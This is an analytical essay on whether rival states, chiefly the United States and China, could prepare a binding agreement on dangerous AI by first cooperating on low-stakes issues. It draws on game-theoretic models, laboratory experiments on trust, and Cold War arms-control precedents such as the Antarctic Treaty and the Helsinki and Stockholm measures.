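# Cooperating first on low-stakes AI issues to prepare later agreements between great powers

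## The argument and what "low stakes" means

Cooperating first on low-stakes issues is a proposed strategy for governing artificial intelligence (AI) among rival states, especially the United States and China. Its advocates think the most dangerous AI systems may eventually require a binding agreement that places substantial limits on the leading powers. They doubt that rivals can reach such an agreement directly, so they suggest starting with matters on which neither government has much to lose, such as shared definitions of technical terms or warnings about accidents, and using the results to prepare for it. Choosing the order in which to negotiate issues is called sequencing. A related term from arms control is the confidence-building measure, a modest step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that reduces fear without limiting anyone's forces.

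"Start small" is hard to disagree with until one asks what the small thing is supposed to do for the big one. Laid out as a chain, the argument has four premises:

1. Rivals can agree on some AI issues now.
2. Agreeing on them changes something that lasts: what each side believes about the other, the precedents on the table, the tools available or the interests at stake.
3. That change makes a harder agreement likelier.
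4. The gain comes in time to matter, and it outweighs what the early cooperation costs.

The argument requires every premise to hold, and each can fail on its own. Two governments may sign a joint statement and forget it. They may build a working hotline without becoming any more willing to accept limits on their best models. Or the whole process may work but take fifteen years, when the technology takes only three to develop. Showing that rivals have signed something establishes only premise 1.

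### Why hard agreements are hard

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to race ahead with a dangerous AI project or hold back. The standard model of this kind of problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does best by racing while the other holds back, and worst by holding back while the other races. Each is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race, even if they understand that they would both be better off if both held back.

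Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, instead describe a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, and races only for fear that the other will. Their reason is that the race itself raises the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the system and of undermining liberal democracy.

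An example with invented payoffs shows why the difference matters. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, racing alone 3, a mutual race 2 and holding back alone 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If the rival's cheating does less harm, so that holding back alone is worth 1.5, the threshold drops to one-third. States can therefore cooperate on low-stakes issues with less trust than they would need on larger ones. In a true prisoner's dilemma, with racing alone worth 5, racing is the better choice in a single encounter whatever the value of *p*, so states need another reason to comply, such as future dealings or a penalty.

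Based on a model of the race, RAND, the American research institute, suggests that incentives will keep favouring speed until states design ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. Common knowledge is demanding because each side has to see the danger, know that the other sees it, and know that the other knows this too.

Even a state that wants restraint must verify that its rival is restraining itself. This was at least feasible for nuclear weapons. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 Foresight Institute strategy meeting, note that enriching material for weapons requires distinctive resources and that satellites can spot nuclear sites. But dangerous AI work can look much like beneficial work, and they doubted that anyone could reliably monitor every developer. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America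 First Meets Safety First*, are more hopeful, and expect the United States and China to check each other's commitments by tracking the use of computing power.

An agreement that makes both sides safer can still fail if one gains more than the other, because a gap in power today may become a threat later. Brundage and Werner place the split between Washington and Beijing in these relative gains. Both want humanity to survive and want the benefits of AI, but their interests diverge on issues between those extremes. A cap on frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, is one such issue. The two sides would prefer different dates for it, because a cap imposed today would preserve the leader's advantage, while in three years the follower may have caught up.

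### Five ways for stakes to be low

An issue is "low-stakes" here if a state loses little when the other side cheats or walks away. Such an issue may still be important. Whether an issue qualifies depends on five factors, and it can do well on some and badly on others.

The most basic is the loss a state suffers when it keeps a deal and its rival defects, meaning the rival breaks or exploits the deal. This loss went from 0 to 1.5 in the calculation above. A government risks almost no such loss by agreeing to a shared glossary of AI terms, but it risks a great deal by halting a major training run.

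Effect on relative power is a separate matter, since an agreement can shift the balance even when everyone keeps it. Safety research is a difficult case because even an honest partner could learn sensitive information from it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses the risks of cooperation in four areas of research and warns that some work, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, involves sensitive information that could leak to the partner.

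Ease of checking varies just as much. A state can largely check a promise to answer a telephone line by calling it, but breaking a promise not to use a certain kind of software may leave no trace visible to outsiders. Reversibility concerns whether a state can get out and recover what it put in. A government cannot take back a technique it has disclosed, though it can soon stop attending meetings.

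Domestic controversy also belongs on the list, because cooperation can hurt leaders politically at home even when the rival behaves well. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, covers a 2019 Foresight meeting where Brian Tse, then at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, chaired a session on China. Tse's summary described technical exchange on AI risk as "much less ideologically or politically controversial". It also recorded the worry that well-meant exchanges might have unforeseen applications that harm another country's security, and a politician who takes up that worry can make the topic controversial.

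In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle that a human being, never an AI system, should decide whether to fire a nuclear weapon. A promise to follow it has very high stakes for the world but requires each government to give up very little. *Military artificial intelligence as contributor to global catastrophic risk* sets out six ways in which AI in or around nuclear forces could make escalation more likely, and rates the danger well above that from drone swarms. But neither government has an obvious wish to hand the choice to a machine, so each is promising to do what it would probably do anyway. If one side secretly automates its launches, the other faces a greater risk of accidental war, but it would have faced the same risk without the promise, and its own missiles still deter an attack. The promise leaves both arsenals unchanged, either side could withdraw from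 it, and few politicians would campaign against it. Its one weakness is that compliance is hard to check, because neither government will let the other's inspectors read its command software. This doesn't increase what either government gives up, but it limits how much each can learn from the other's keeping the promise.

### What the harder agreement might contain

Advocates tend to be vaguer about the later agreements than about the first steps. A great-power agreement might cap the computing power used to train a model, forbid deployment until a model has passed agreed tests, or suspend one dangerous line of research. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sketches four bodies of increasing strength that could run such an agreement. The weakest would set safety standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance. The second,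 like the International Atomic Energy Agency or the World Trade Organization, would also verify compliance, rule on breaches and authorise states to impose sanctions. The third could also enforce its rulings itself. The strongest would control the dangerous materials and develop the technology outside the great powers' control, as an international authority would have done for atomic energy under the failed American plans of 1946.

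Dafoe thought the standards body was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. He mostly asked questions about the others, including whether great powers would ever give up so much control. The early steps have to accomplish more when the final agreement is more ambitious. It is fairly easy to see how a shared glossary might lead to a standards agency, but much harder to see how it would lead to governments handing over their chips. Premise 3 is therefore more believable when the final agreement is more modest, and anyone who relies on it should say which agreement they mean.

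### Where the idea comes from

Dafoe's agenda also contains an early version of the sequence. He wrote that international cooperation often begins with norms (rough shared understandings of what conduct is unacceptable), proceeds to weak bilateral or regional treaties, and consolidates with institutions. He saw many near-term problems, including autonomous weapons and AI-enabled hacking, as "lite" versions of the larger ones, and thought solving them might lay a foundation. This was a generalisation in a list of research questions, and Dafoe did not compare cases in which weak treaties grew strong with cases in which they stayed weak.

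More useful, for anyone trying to test the argument, are his six conjectures about when cooperation on transformative AI becomes likelier:

- the parties see a strong interest in reaching an agreement;
- they otherwise have a trusting relationship;
- they broadly agree on what the deal should look like;
- they can verify compliance easily, publicly and fast;
- a party runs little risk if the other defects, for instance because a cheater would need a long time to break out;
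- the incentives to defect are otherwise low.

Dafoe thought AI compared poorly with other fields on the last four. He saw more hope in the first, if governments came to regard unrestricted racing as a threat to their existence, and in the second, because in 2018 China and the West were getting on well by the standards of past arms races. That description of their relations no longer fits. By April 2025 Brundage and Werner were writing of "fierce competition" and of the difficulty of negotiating during a trade war.

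Small cooperative steps could plausibly improve some of these conditions by building trust, settling the wording of a deal and producing better ways to check compliance. But a hotline would not lengthen the time a cheater needs to build a decisive system, or reduce the advantage of building one. Those depend mainly on the technology, so the case for starting small also depends on the technology developing favorably.

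The most concise statement of the idea came out of the 2018 Foresight meeting, which several of Dafoe's colleagues attended. Duettmann and colleagues recommended starting early with "concrete issues with lower stakes", so that later efforts would have past agreements and working arrangements to build on. In the one paragraph they wrote on the subject, they suggested starting with shared frameworks, curricula and benchmarks.

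A year later, Imbrie and Kania (2019) gave policymakers something closer to a sequence of steps in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In an article also published by CSET, they write that the American, Chinese and Russian governments would start with common definitions. Joint reviews of safety research would follow, along with talks between experts who do not negotiate for their governments (Track II dialogues) and talks that mix such experts with officials. Discussion of how to test and verify AI systems could later move into meetings between militaries. Governments would open channels for sharing research that makes accidents less likely only "if these early initiatives prove effective". The model for that last step was the permissive action link, a cryptographic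 lock against unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which the United States developed and offered to share during the Cold War.

Imbrie and Kania acknowledged that helping a rival make its AI more reliable may allow it to field AI-enabled weapons sooner and use them more effectively. The steps they proposed also stop short of what later advocates want, since the last one is shared failsafe mechanisms and none commits a state to limiting its capabilities. They make a good case for early cooperation as a way to prevent accidents, but anyone who wants it to lead to binding limits has to work out the remaining steps.

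Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, went further in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (November 2020). He called governing such weapons a "dry-run, and precedent" for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. In both cases, he argued, states face a natural and dangerous race, secrecy is likely, and the systems may behave in ways their owners fail to predict. Civilian bodies such as the OECD deliberately exclude military questions so that members can agree, so they get no practice with the issues that would dominate an AGI race. Autonomous weapons were unpopular with the public and with AI researchers, and few companies had invested in them yet, so Aguirre thought they were the easiest issue for military powers to agree on.

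Lethal weapons are an odd choice for a low-stakes issue, and a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Aguirre posted the essay, said that civilian AI or supercomputing would surely be easier. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone cares about an agreement on something like internet connectivity, and that the point was to show that agreement is possible on something consequential for militaries. This reply seems right but limited, and it raises a problem for the whole strategy, because an agreement on an easier issue is weaker evidence that harder agreements are possible.

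Other critics disputed the later steps of the argument. Bogosian, in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, had already urged people worried about AI risk to stay out of the campaign. When Aguirre posted his essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader named Ben feared that a weapons treaty would use up the goodwill that states and companies had for setting global rules. Ben also saw at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of science, engineering or commercial services, where a treaty about warfare would have little effect. Another reader, Oliver, argued that people trust a rule-maker who has not made bad rules before, so a bad early treaty could hurt later rule-making. Aguirre saw no reason to think goodwill was limited. His intuition was that agreements provide precedents and mechanisms for further agreements, though he allowed that they might work more like political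 capital, which a party can use only once. Most of the dispute over premises 3 and 4 is about whether early agreements help or hinder later ones, which intuition can't settle.

In Rohin Shah's newsletter issue *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, from January 2021, a contributor named Nicholas accepted the case for a trial run but thought it intractable to get every relevant state to sign. Later events supported that doubt. United Nations talks failed to agree on a ban on AI weapons in December 2021, as Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) reported. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues later judged that these weapons were already too numerous and too useful for a ban to win support, and argued for limits on their use instead. The commenter who had proposed civilian issues predicted this difficulty in 2020, saying that AI weapons looked like a relatively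 easy area at the time but would get harder in proportion to their value on the battlefield. An issue that is easy to concede now may therefore become harder to concede before diplomats have set an agenda.

Proponents describe three ways a small agreement may help later ones. It may test trust by letting each side see, at little risk, whether the other keeps its word. It may set a precedent by producing wording or procedures that negotiators can reuse. Or it may build the infrastructure that a harder agreement would need, including hotlines, experts who know one another and verification tools. One of these can last without the others. A hotline may keep working long after trust has gone, and two governments that have learned only to distrust each other can still borrow a clause from the last treaty.

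## How small steps can test whether a rival will keep its word

The idea of testing a rival in small steps goes back at least to *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, in which the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked what makes an agreement hold when no court can enforce it. He answered that each side keeps its word because cheating would destroy later deals that are worth more than whatever it could gain now. But each side also has to believe that the other sees things this way, and neither may want to risk a large issue on that belief. Schelling suggested negotiating some minor items for "practice". Each side risks a little, and by keeping the small bargain it shows that it understands the value of good faith.

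Negotiators can also divide a single bargain into small steps. In Schelling's example, two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second has a reason to keep the money, so neither wants to pay first. If they split each gift into, say, a hundred payments of $10,000, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither ever has more than one payment at risk. Whoever pays second still has a reason to skip the last payment, because no later payments depend on it, but by then only $10,000 is at stake.

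Schelling thought penalties, too, are more believable in small steps. If a donor threatens to end all its aid over any misuse, the recipient may not believe it, because ending the aid would hurt the donor too. A small cut for each small misuse is more believable, and after a few cuts the recipient has seen the donor follow through. An AI agreement whose only penalty is total withdrawal would have the same weakness as the threat to end all aid.

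He also worried about running out of small issues. If East and West settled everything except the final disposition of territory and armaments, he wrote in a footnote, they might be unable to start talks on it. He also saw a danger that minor issues could become so tied to the big one that willingness to discuss them would look like eagerness for the whole settlement. He therefore advised adversaries who hope for a large settlement to keep some minor business open.

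### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows that small steps can fail as a test even when everyone behaves well at first.

Two states deal with each other in rounds. In a round with stakes *s*, each gains *s* if both keep the deal. A state that cheats gains 2*s* and its victim loses 20*s*, because falling behind is harmful. After any cheating, cooperation ends for good and both get 0 in every later round.

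The rival may be patient or opportunistic, depending on its discount factor, which is how much a payoff next round is worth to it compared with the same payoff now. A patient rival has a discount factor of 0.9, so it values cooperating forever at stakes of 1 at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, more than the 2 it could get by cheating. An opportunist has a discount factor of 0.4 and values the same cooperation at only about 1.7, so it cheats. The first state is patient, and the rival knows this. The first state believes that the rival is patient with probability 0.6.

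If the first state starts at full stakes of 1, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Staying out is worth 0, so it stays out, even though the rival is probably trustworthy.

Starting at stakes of 0.1 and moving up to 1 if all goes well is hardly better. An opportunist can cheat now for 0.2, or it can behave for one round, collect 0.1, and then cheat for 2, which is worth 0.8 to it today. Waiting is worth 0.9 in total, so it behaves in the first round. Since both types of rival pass the test, the first state still puts the odds at 60% and faces the same bad bet one round later. The whole plan is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 2, or −1.7, to the first state.

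The test works only if the opportunist would rather cheat now than wait. If stakes multiply by *g* each round, cheating now gives it 2*s*, while behaving once and cheating next time gives it *s* + 0.4 × 2*gs*. Waiting is no better than cheating now when *g* is at most (2 − 1)/(0.4 × 2) = 1.25. So if stakes rise by at most 25% a round, the opportunist cheats at once, at stakes of 0.1, and the victim loses 2 instead of 20. (At exactly 25% the opportunist is indifferent, and the example assumes that it cheats.) With a patient rival, raising stakes this way is worth about 5.3, so the plan is worth 0.6 × 5.3 − 0.4 × 2, or about +2.4. The two states, which could not cooperate at full stakes or with one small step first, can now do so, with eleven increases to get from 0.1 to 1.

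Passing a trivial test therefore proves little when a much larger prize follows immediately. Two governments that agreed on a glossary of AI terms and then went directly to a cap on training would be like the state that jumped from 0.1 to 1.

If the first state makes its first step even smaller, starting at 0.01, it can lose only 0.2, but it then needs 21 increases to reach full stakes, and the delay cuts the plan's value to about 1.1. The safe pace also depends on how impatient an opportunist would be, which the first state can't observe. If the opportunist's discount factor were 0.45, the limit would fall from 25% to about 11% a round, and reaching full stakes would take 22 increases.

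Early success can also undermine the test. An opportunist would have cheated in the first round, so a rival that kept its word must be patient. Both states would then gain by abandoning the schedule, since going straight to full stakes is worth 10 to each of them and continuing to raise the stakes gradually is worth only 5.7. But an opportunist that expects this will keep its word in the first round and cheat once the stakes jump, so good behaviour no longer reveals anything. The schedule works only if both sides are known to be willing to stick to it even when they are tempted to speed up, as they would be after a successful summit.

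Joel Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) analyses a partnership of this kind, in which two partners set the stakes together and each is unsure whether to trust the other. It shows that a strong condition on renegotiation, meaning the partners' freedom to revise their plan, singles out an equilibrium in which they start small and neither could do better by changing only its own behaviour. His companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, examines the most efficient equilibria. The partners again generally start small, their behaviour quickly reveals whether they are trustworthy, and trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first. Watson contrasts this speed with the outcome under renegotiation, which seems to imply that partners who cannot bind themselves to a schedule should expect to learn about each other more slowly.

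*Starting small to communicate* (2020) later applied similar reasoning to information. In its model, one party repeatedly advises another, who privately knows how far their interests conflict. If the possible conflict is large, the stakes have to rise over time. This model is closer than the cheating game to governments warning each other about failures in their AI systems, because each side would watch how the other used what it learned.

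### What makes a signal believable

The opportunist in the worked example has the same payoffs as a patient state but cares less about the future. In a model built by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, states instead differ in their payoffs. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes the model and tests it in a laboratory. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner. For a hostile state, these payoffs are reversed. Either type loses 1 if the other side exploits it and gets 0 if both defect. The states meet twice, and the payoffs in the first meeting are those in the second multiplied by a factor α, so a low α means a low-stakes first step.

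Kydd argued that there should be some size of step that only benign states are willing to take, because hostile states lose more by cooperating, since they give up the chance to exploit someone. This was a response to a pessimistic argument associated with offensive realism, the theory that states can never be confident of one another's intentions and have to assume the worst. According to that argument, hostile states would be willing to fake any step that is safe enough for a benign state to take, so the only steps they wouldn't fake are too dangerous to take.

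The payoffs determine how large that step has to be. Let *t* be the probability that the other state is benign. A hostile state that pretends to be benign in the first meeting gives up α whatever the other side does. In return, it can exploit a benign partner in the second meeting, which is worth 2*t* on average, so it won't pretend if α is above 2*t*. A benign state that cooperates in the first meeting gains α if its partner is benign and loses α if not. It also gains an average of 2*t* from the cooperation that follows. When *t* is below one-half, cooperating is worthwhile for a benign state as long as α is below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

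Kydd's optimistic result is that a suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other, because the upper limit is always above the lower one. But the range between them can be very narrow. At *t* = 1/3, α can be anywhere from about 0.67 to 2. At *t* = 0.1, it has to lie between 0.20 and 0.25, and at *t* = 0.13, between 0.26 and 0.35. Negotiators who put the level of trust at 0.1 when it was really 0.13 would therefore choose a first step outside the suitable range.

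In the earlier example, no single preliminary step works, so the plan needs a ladder of several steps. The opportunist would cheat at once only if the step were at least 80% of full stakes, and at that size the plan is worth about −0.5 because the loss from being cheated is so large.

Kydd's model raises a problem for starting with low-stakes issues. An issue is safer to try when a state would lose less from its rival's cheating, but a rival with bad intentions usually gives up less by behaving well on it too. The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, for example, requires so little of either government that a hostile one would have signed as readily as a friendly one. The statement is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, though it may be valuable for other reasons.

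Yoder and Haynes ran their test at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for real money. In each game, the computer assigned each player a benign or hostile type and told both players the chance that their partner was benign (one-third, one-half or two-thirds). It also set the first-round stakes at one of six levels, from 0.2 to 2 times those in the second round. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

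The results matched Kydd's prediction. At the lowest stakes, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so cooperating was only weak evidence that a player was benign. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85% of these moves, but few players of either type cooperated first. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first stakes were moderate.

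Even then, benign pairs mostly failed. Their success rate, averaged over the three levels of trust, peaked at just over 40%. At the highest level of trust it peaked at 54%, compared with the 100% the theory predicts. At the lowest, benign pairs failed 60 to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Many players were too suspicious. Benign players defected in the first round 43% of the time even when cooperating was the better bet. For instance, at high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, a benign player could expect $0.91 from cooperating at first and $0.65 from defecting. The defectors also learned less from their partners' choices. After seeing a partner cooperate, they raised their estimate of the chance that the partner was benign by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated. They guessed the partner's type correctly less often (65% compared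 with 79%).

A well-chosen first step can help two trustworthy rivals recognise that they can trust each other, but it is far from reliable. It works worst when the rivals start out distrustful, which is when governments most need it.

### Gradual increases and sudden ones

In an experiment at Renmin University of China in Beijing in July 2010, economists compared raising stakes gradually with going straight to high stakes. The 256 subjects, most of them students, played in fixed groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points and chose whether to put a set number of them, the stake, into a common project. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, the contributors lost their stakes. Players knew the current stake but not later ones, and after each round they learned only whether all four had contributed.

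Eighteen groups played for a stake of 14 from the start. Another eighteen played six rounds at 2 and then jumped to 14, and eighteen more rose from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 before reaching 14. In round seven, when every group played for 14 for the first time, the project succeeded in 12 of the gradual groups, 6 of those that had jumped and 3 of those that had started at 14, and the differences lasted. With so few groups, the gradual groups' advantage over those that jumped falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06 across the last six rounds), but their advantage over those that started at 14 is clearly significant.

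Before the jump in stakes, the groups that had stayed at 2 succeeded about 70% of the time, as often as the groups whose stakes rose gradually. Six rounds at low stakes did not prepare them for the higher stakes of the seventh. The share of individuals who contributed fell by only 15 percentage points, but the success rate fell by about 40 points because a group failed if even one member didn't contribute. Groups that failed in one round succeeded in the next less than 20% of the time. In this respect, an agreement between two states would be less fragile than a group of four, and one among a dozen AI powers would be more fragile.

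This game has no opportunists, because a player whose partners all contribute does best by contributing too. It resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in the race to superintelligence. The jump in Beijing therefore failed because players who had every reason to cooperate lost confidence in one another, not because an opportunist had been waiting for it, as in the worked example. Keeping the jump secret, as the Beijing experimenters did, would stop an opportunist from planning for it but would not reassure an honest partner.

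*Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) used a game that rewards cheating. Pairs of students at the University of Wisconsin played a prisoner's dilemma in two stages. Before starting, each player proposed how to divide ten tokens between the stages, and the computer used one of the two proposals. In each stage, a player could keep that stage's tokens or give them to the partner, who received three times as many. The students repeated this with new partners for 20 rounds in two of the sessions and 40 in a third.

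Pairs earned most when about one-third of the stakes came first and two-thirds second. That first step is much larger than the tenth in the worked example. If the first stage is too small, people who don't intend to cooperate later will cooperate in it anyway, so it reveals less about them. The larger second stage also gives them more reason to cheat. Players moved towards starting small as they gained experience. In the 20-round sessions, the share who tended to put the smaller stakes first rose from 36% in the first six rounds to 54% in the last six. In the longer session, it rose from 45% to 64%. These samples are small, at 44 and 22 people.

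Andreoni and colleagues unexpectedly found that, in the later rounds, pairs with a near-even split earned about 19% more when the players had chosen it than when a computer had drawn it at random, as in earlier sessions. Players also cooperated more when they could infer that their partner had asked for a balanced split too. They seem to have learned something about their partner when the partner proposed a sensible sequence. Governments might likewise learn something about a rival that offers a gradual plan, at least until opportunists learn to offer one too.

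### Moving first without a deal

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for rivals who could not agree on anything. Under graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), one side announces a modest concession, carries it out on schedule whatever the other does, and invites a concession in return. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be larger. Throughout, the first side keeps enough strength to defend itself, and it answers any exploitation with a limited penalty before offering conciliation again.

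GRIT avoids the problem of who goes first, which in Schelling's analysis includes the fear of looking too eager. Its weakness, as in the worked example, is that an opportunist that expects the concessions to grow quickly has good reason to reciprocate the early ones.

*Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) tested the method on 96 people, who each played 30 trials against a simulated partner. The partner cooperated half the time in the first ten trials. In the next ten, it either continued as before or followed a GRIT strategy, in which it announced conciliatory moves, carried them out and sometimes retaliated. In the last ten, it always cooperated. *Styles of Announcing Conciliation* (Lindskold and Finch, 1981) varied the announcement. After ten trials, some of the 48 subjects received a handwritten note offering to cooperate if they did too, others received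 a GRIT-style note that began by promising cooperation, and a third group received no note.

In another experiment from this line of research, a programmed opponent first retaliated with varying strength when people penalized it, then began to send honest promises of cooperation. People who had met retaliation equal to their own penalty cooperated more at first than those who had met some other amount, although the difference from those who had met no retaliation was not significant. The early advantage soon faded, probably because the opponent kept its promises even to people who were exploiting them, which Osgood's plan would not have allowed.

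The experimenters wrote the partner's strategy in advance, so the partner had no intentions to discover. Experiments like these can therefore show whether conciliation leads people to cooperate, but not whether a government could use it to tell a trustworthy rival from one that is only pretending to be.

### From students to states

Yoder and Haynes thought their use of students made some of their findings more convincing and others less. If foreign-policy professionals reason more carefully than undergraduates, the direction of the effects should hold for them too, and their cooperation might come closer to what the theory predicts. But the two groups may differ in other ways. In earlier research that Yoder and Haynes cite, military officers and students made different choices and handled uncertainty differently when they read about real-world policy problems. Participants in a laboratory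 also don't have to answer to a legislature if a rival cheats.

Players in these games also find out quickly and for certain what happened, which governments often can't do. If a state takes three rounds to detect that its rival is cheating on a small agreement, it may spend those rounds moving towards a larger one. Schelling advised writing the bargain in terms of something observable, even when the parties really care about something else. A first step therefore has to be checkable and require enough sacrifice to indicate whether the rival will keep its word.

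A player's type stays fixed for a whole game, but governments change. Suppose the two states in the worked example have reached full stakes, and each round brings some chance that a government with an opportunist's patience takes power in the rival's capital. In one more round of cooperation, the first state gains 1 if no such government has taken power and loses 20 if one has and cheats. Once the chance of such a takeover exceeds 1/21 a round, or about 5%, the deal isn't worth continuing, however well the rival behaved while the stakes were rising. If a round lasts a year, that is a little under one chance in five over a four-year presidential term.

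Officials in the same government can also read a rival's signals differently. The suspicious players at Purdue inferred less from the same cooperative move than the others did, and a state may have officials of both kinds in different ministries. A promotion or an election can then change what a past agreement seems to prove, even if the rival has done nothing new.

A test that selects for patient rivals may also select for slow negotiators. A patient rival keeps agreements because it values the future, but for the same reason it can hold out for better terms.

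The assumption that fits AI worst is that payoffs stay proportional to the stakes. In the worked example, cheating always gains a rival twice the current stakes, and a patient rival resists because it values lasting cooperation at ten times those stakes. If a technical breakthrough made cheating worth eleven times the stakes, the same rival would cheat. Its honest record up to then would have shown only how it behaves when the temptation is small.

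Technology can also raise the stakes of an agreement whose terms haven't changed. Sharing information about how models fail might give away little this year and expose a valuable method the next. The states in the example can hold each increase to 25% because they decide when to take the next step. If a new model raises the stakes of an AI agreement tenfold, an opportunist that expected the jump will have kept its word until then, so its record won't distinguish it from a reliable partner.

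## How one agreement sets the terms of the next

An agreement with a rival may be useful even if it reveals little about the rival's intentions, because later negotiators can start from its terms. Unlike a precedent in domestic law, which later courts have to follow, a precedent between states works only by changing what negotiators find easy to propose and awkward to refuse. No court can make a great power repeat the terms of an old agreement on a new subject.

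Suppose two governments have agreed to warn each other about serious failures of AI systems that control power grids. A few years later they open talks on failures of frontier models. The quickest way to write a first draft is to copy the old agreement and change which systems it covers, since ministries in both capitals have already cleared the wording. A delegate who dislikes its definition of "serious" has to justify a change and probably offer something in return. Most of the definition will therefore survive unless somebody cares enough to contest it.

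Procedures carry over from one agreement to the next because a government that has accepted a procedure once finds it harder to argue against it. A government that has never admitted foreign inspectors can claim that inspection would ruin its security. Once it has admitted a few and suffered no harm, it can still refuse more, but the dispute is now about how many, how often and where. Stated principles carry over because going back on them is embarrassing. A leader who has publicly endorsed human control over some class of weapon can drop that position later, but has to explain why to allies, voters and officials who planned around it. Governments reverse themselves often enough to show that they can withstand this embarrassment.

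None of this depends on trust. Two governments that expect the worst of each other may even prefer to reuse wording that both sides' lawyers have already checked for traps. But a wary government may refuse a harmless agreement, or weaken the text before signing, because it dislikes the later agreements that others could build on it.

### Inspection in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 kept Antarctica free of military bases and nuclear explosions. *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019) recounts that the United States led the negotiations, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union might put nuclear weapons there. Each active party could send observers to inspect any station at any time, along with any ship or aircraft unloading there. Neither superpower gave up much by agreeing, because neither had military forces there to hide.

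Eisenhower's officials liked the idea of arms control in Antarctica partly because they thought it would set no precedent. They reasoned that the continent was so isolated that arms control there would "not influence [broader] disarmament negotiations, either favorably or unfavorably". But Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, later told Congress that the Antarctic Treaty was a precedent in disarmament, and that the United States would lose credibility if it rejected inspection in Antarctica while demanding it elsewhere.

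Musto notes that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans "military bases and fortifications", military manoeuvres and weapons tests in nearly the same words as the Antarctic Treaty. American negotiators also wanted the same unrestricted right of inspection in space, but the Soviet side argued that safety required advance approval and reciprocity, and got both. In the talks that led to the Seabed Treaty of 1971, the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military activity, as in Antarctica, but the United States narrowed the ban to nuclear weapons. Each superpower cited the Antarctic model when it suited its position and otherwise argued that the new case was different.

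All three treaties were also easier to reach because states had not yet stationed weapons in Antarctica, in outer space or on the seabed. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Antarctic Treaty* puts it, excluding arms is easier than removing them. The absence of weapons could explain why the later treaties exist, even without a precedent. The copied phrases are better evidence of precedent, because the absence of weapons would not have led separate groups of diplomats to choose the same words.

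A white paper from Kobe University claims that the acceptance of inspection in Antarctica paved the way for the inspection rules in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. This is hard to believe, because Moscow accepted inspectors in Antarctica in 1959 but took another 27 years to accept automatic inspection of its military activities at home. The low stakes that made the Antarctic precedent easy to set also made it easy to dismiss. Latin American diplomats, who banned nuclear weapons from their own region in 1967, discounted the Antarctic treaty as covering an area "of eternal snow".

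### From Helsinki to the treaty on conventional forces

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states promised, among other things, to announce their largest military exercises in advance. The promise was not legally binding. An American paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library called this measure and an exchange of observers "modest but significant" and noted that the smaller European countries had pressed for them.

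The same 35 states agreed on much stricter rules at Stockholm in 1986. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* describes both sets of rules. In 1990, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited the weapons themselves.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | CFE, 1990 |
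|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or limit | Exercises of more than 25,000 troops | Exercises of at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 20,000 tanks and 20,000 artillery pieces for each bloc, among other ceilings |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days, and one to two years for the largest exercises | Regular exchange of data on forces and weapons |
| Foreign observers | Voluntary | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Inspectors in place of exercise observers |
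| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal | A quota based on each state's number of units and sites, with no right of refusal at declared sites |
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of the border | As far as the Urals | As far as the Urals |

On paper, this looks like steady progress from a courtesy to a binding limit. In one small respect, the old rules remained the default. States could not give 42 days' notice of exercises starting in the first 42 days of 1987, so an annex to the Stockholm text kept the Helsinki rules in force for those exercises (copy at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1986).

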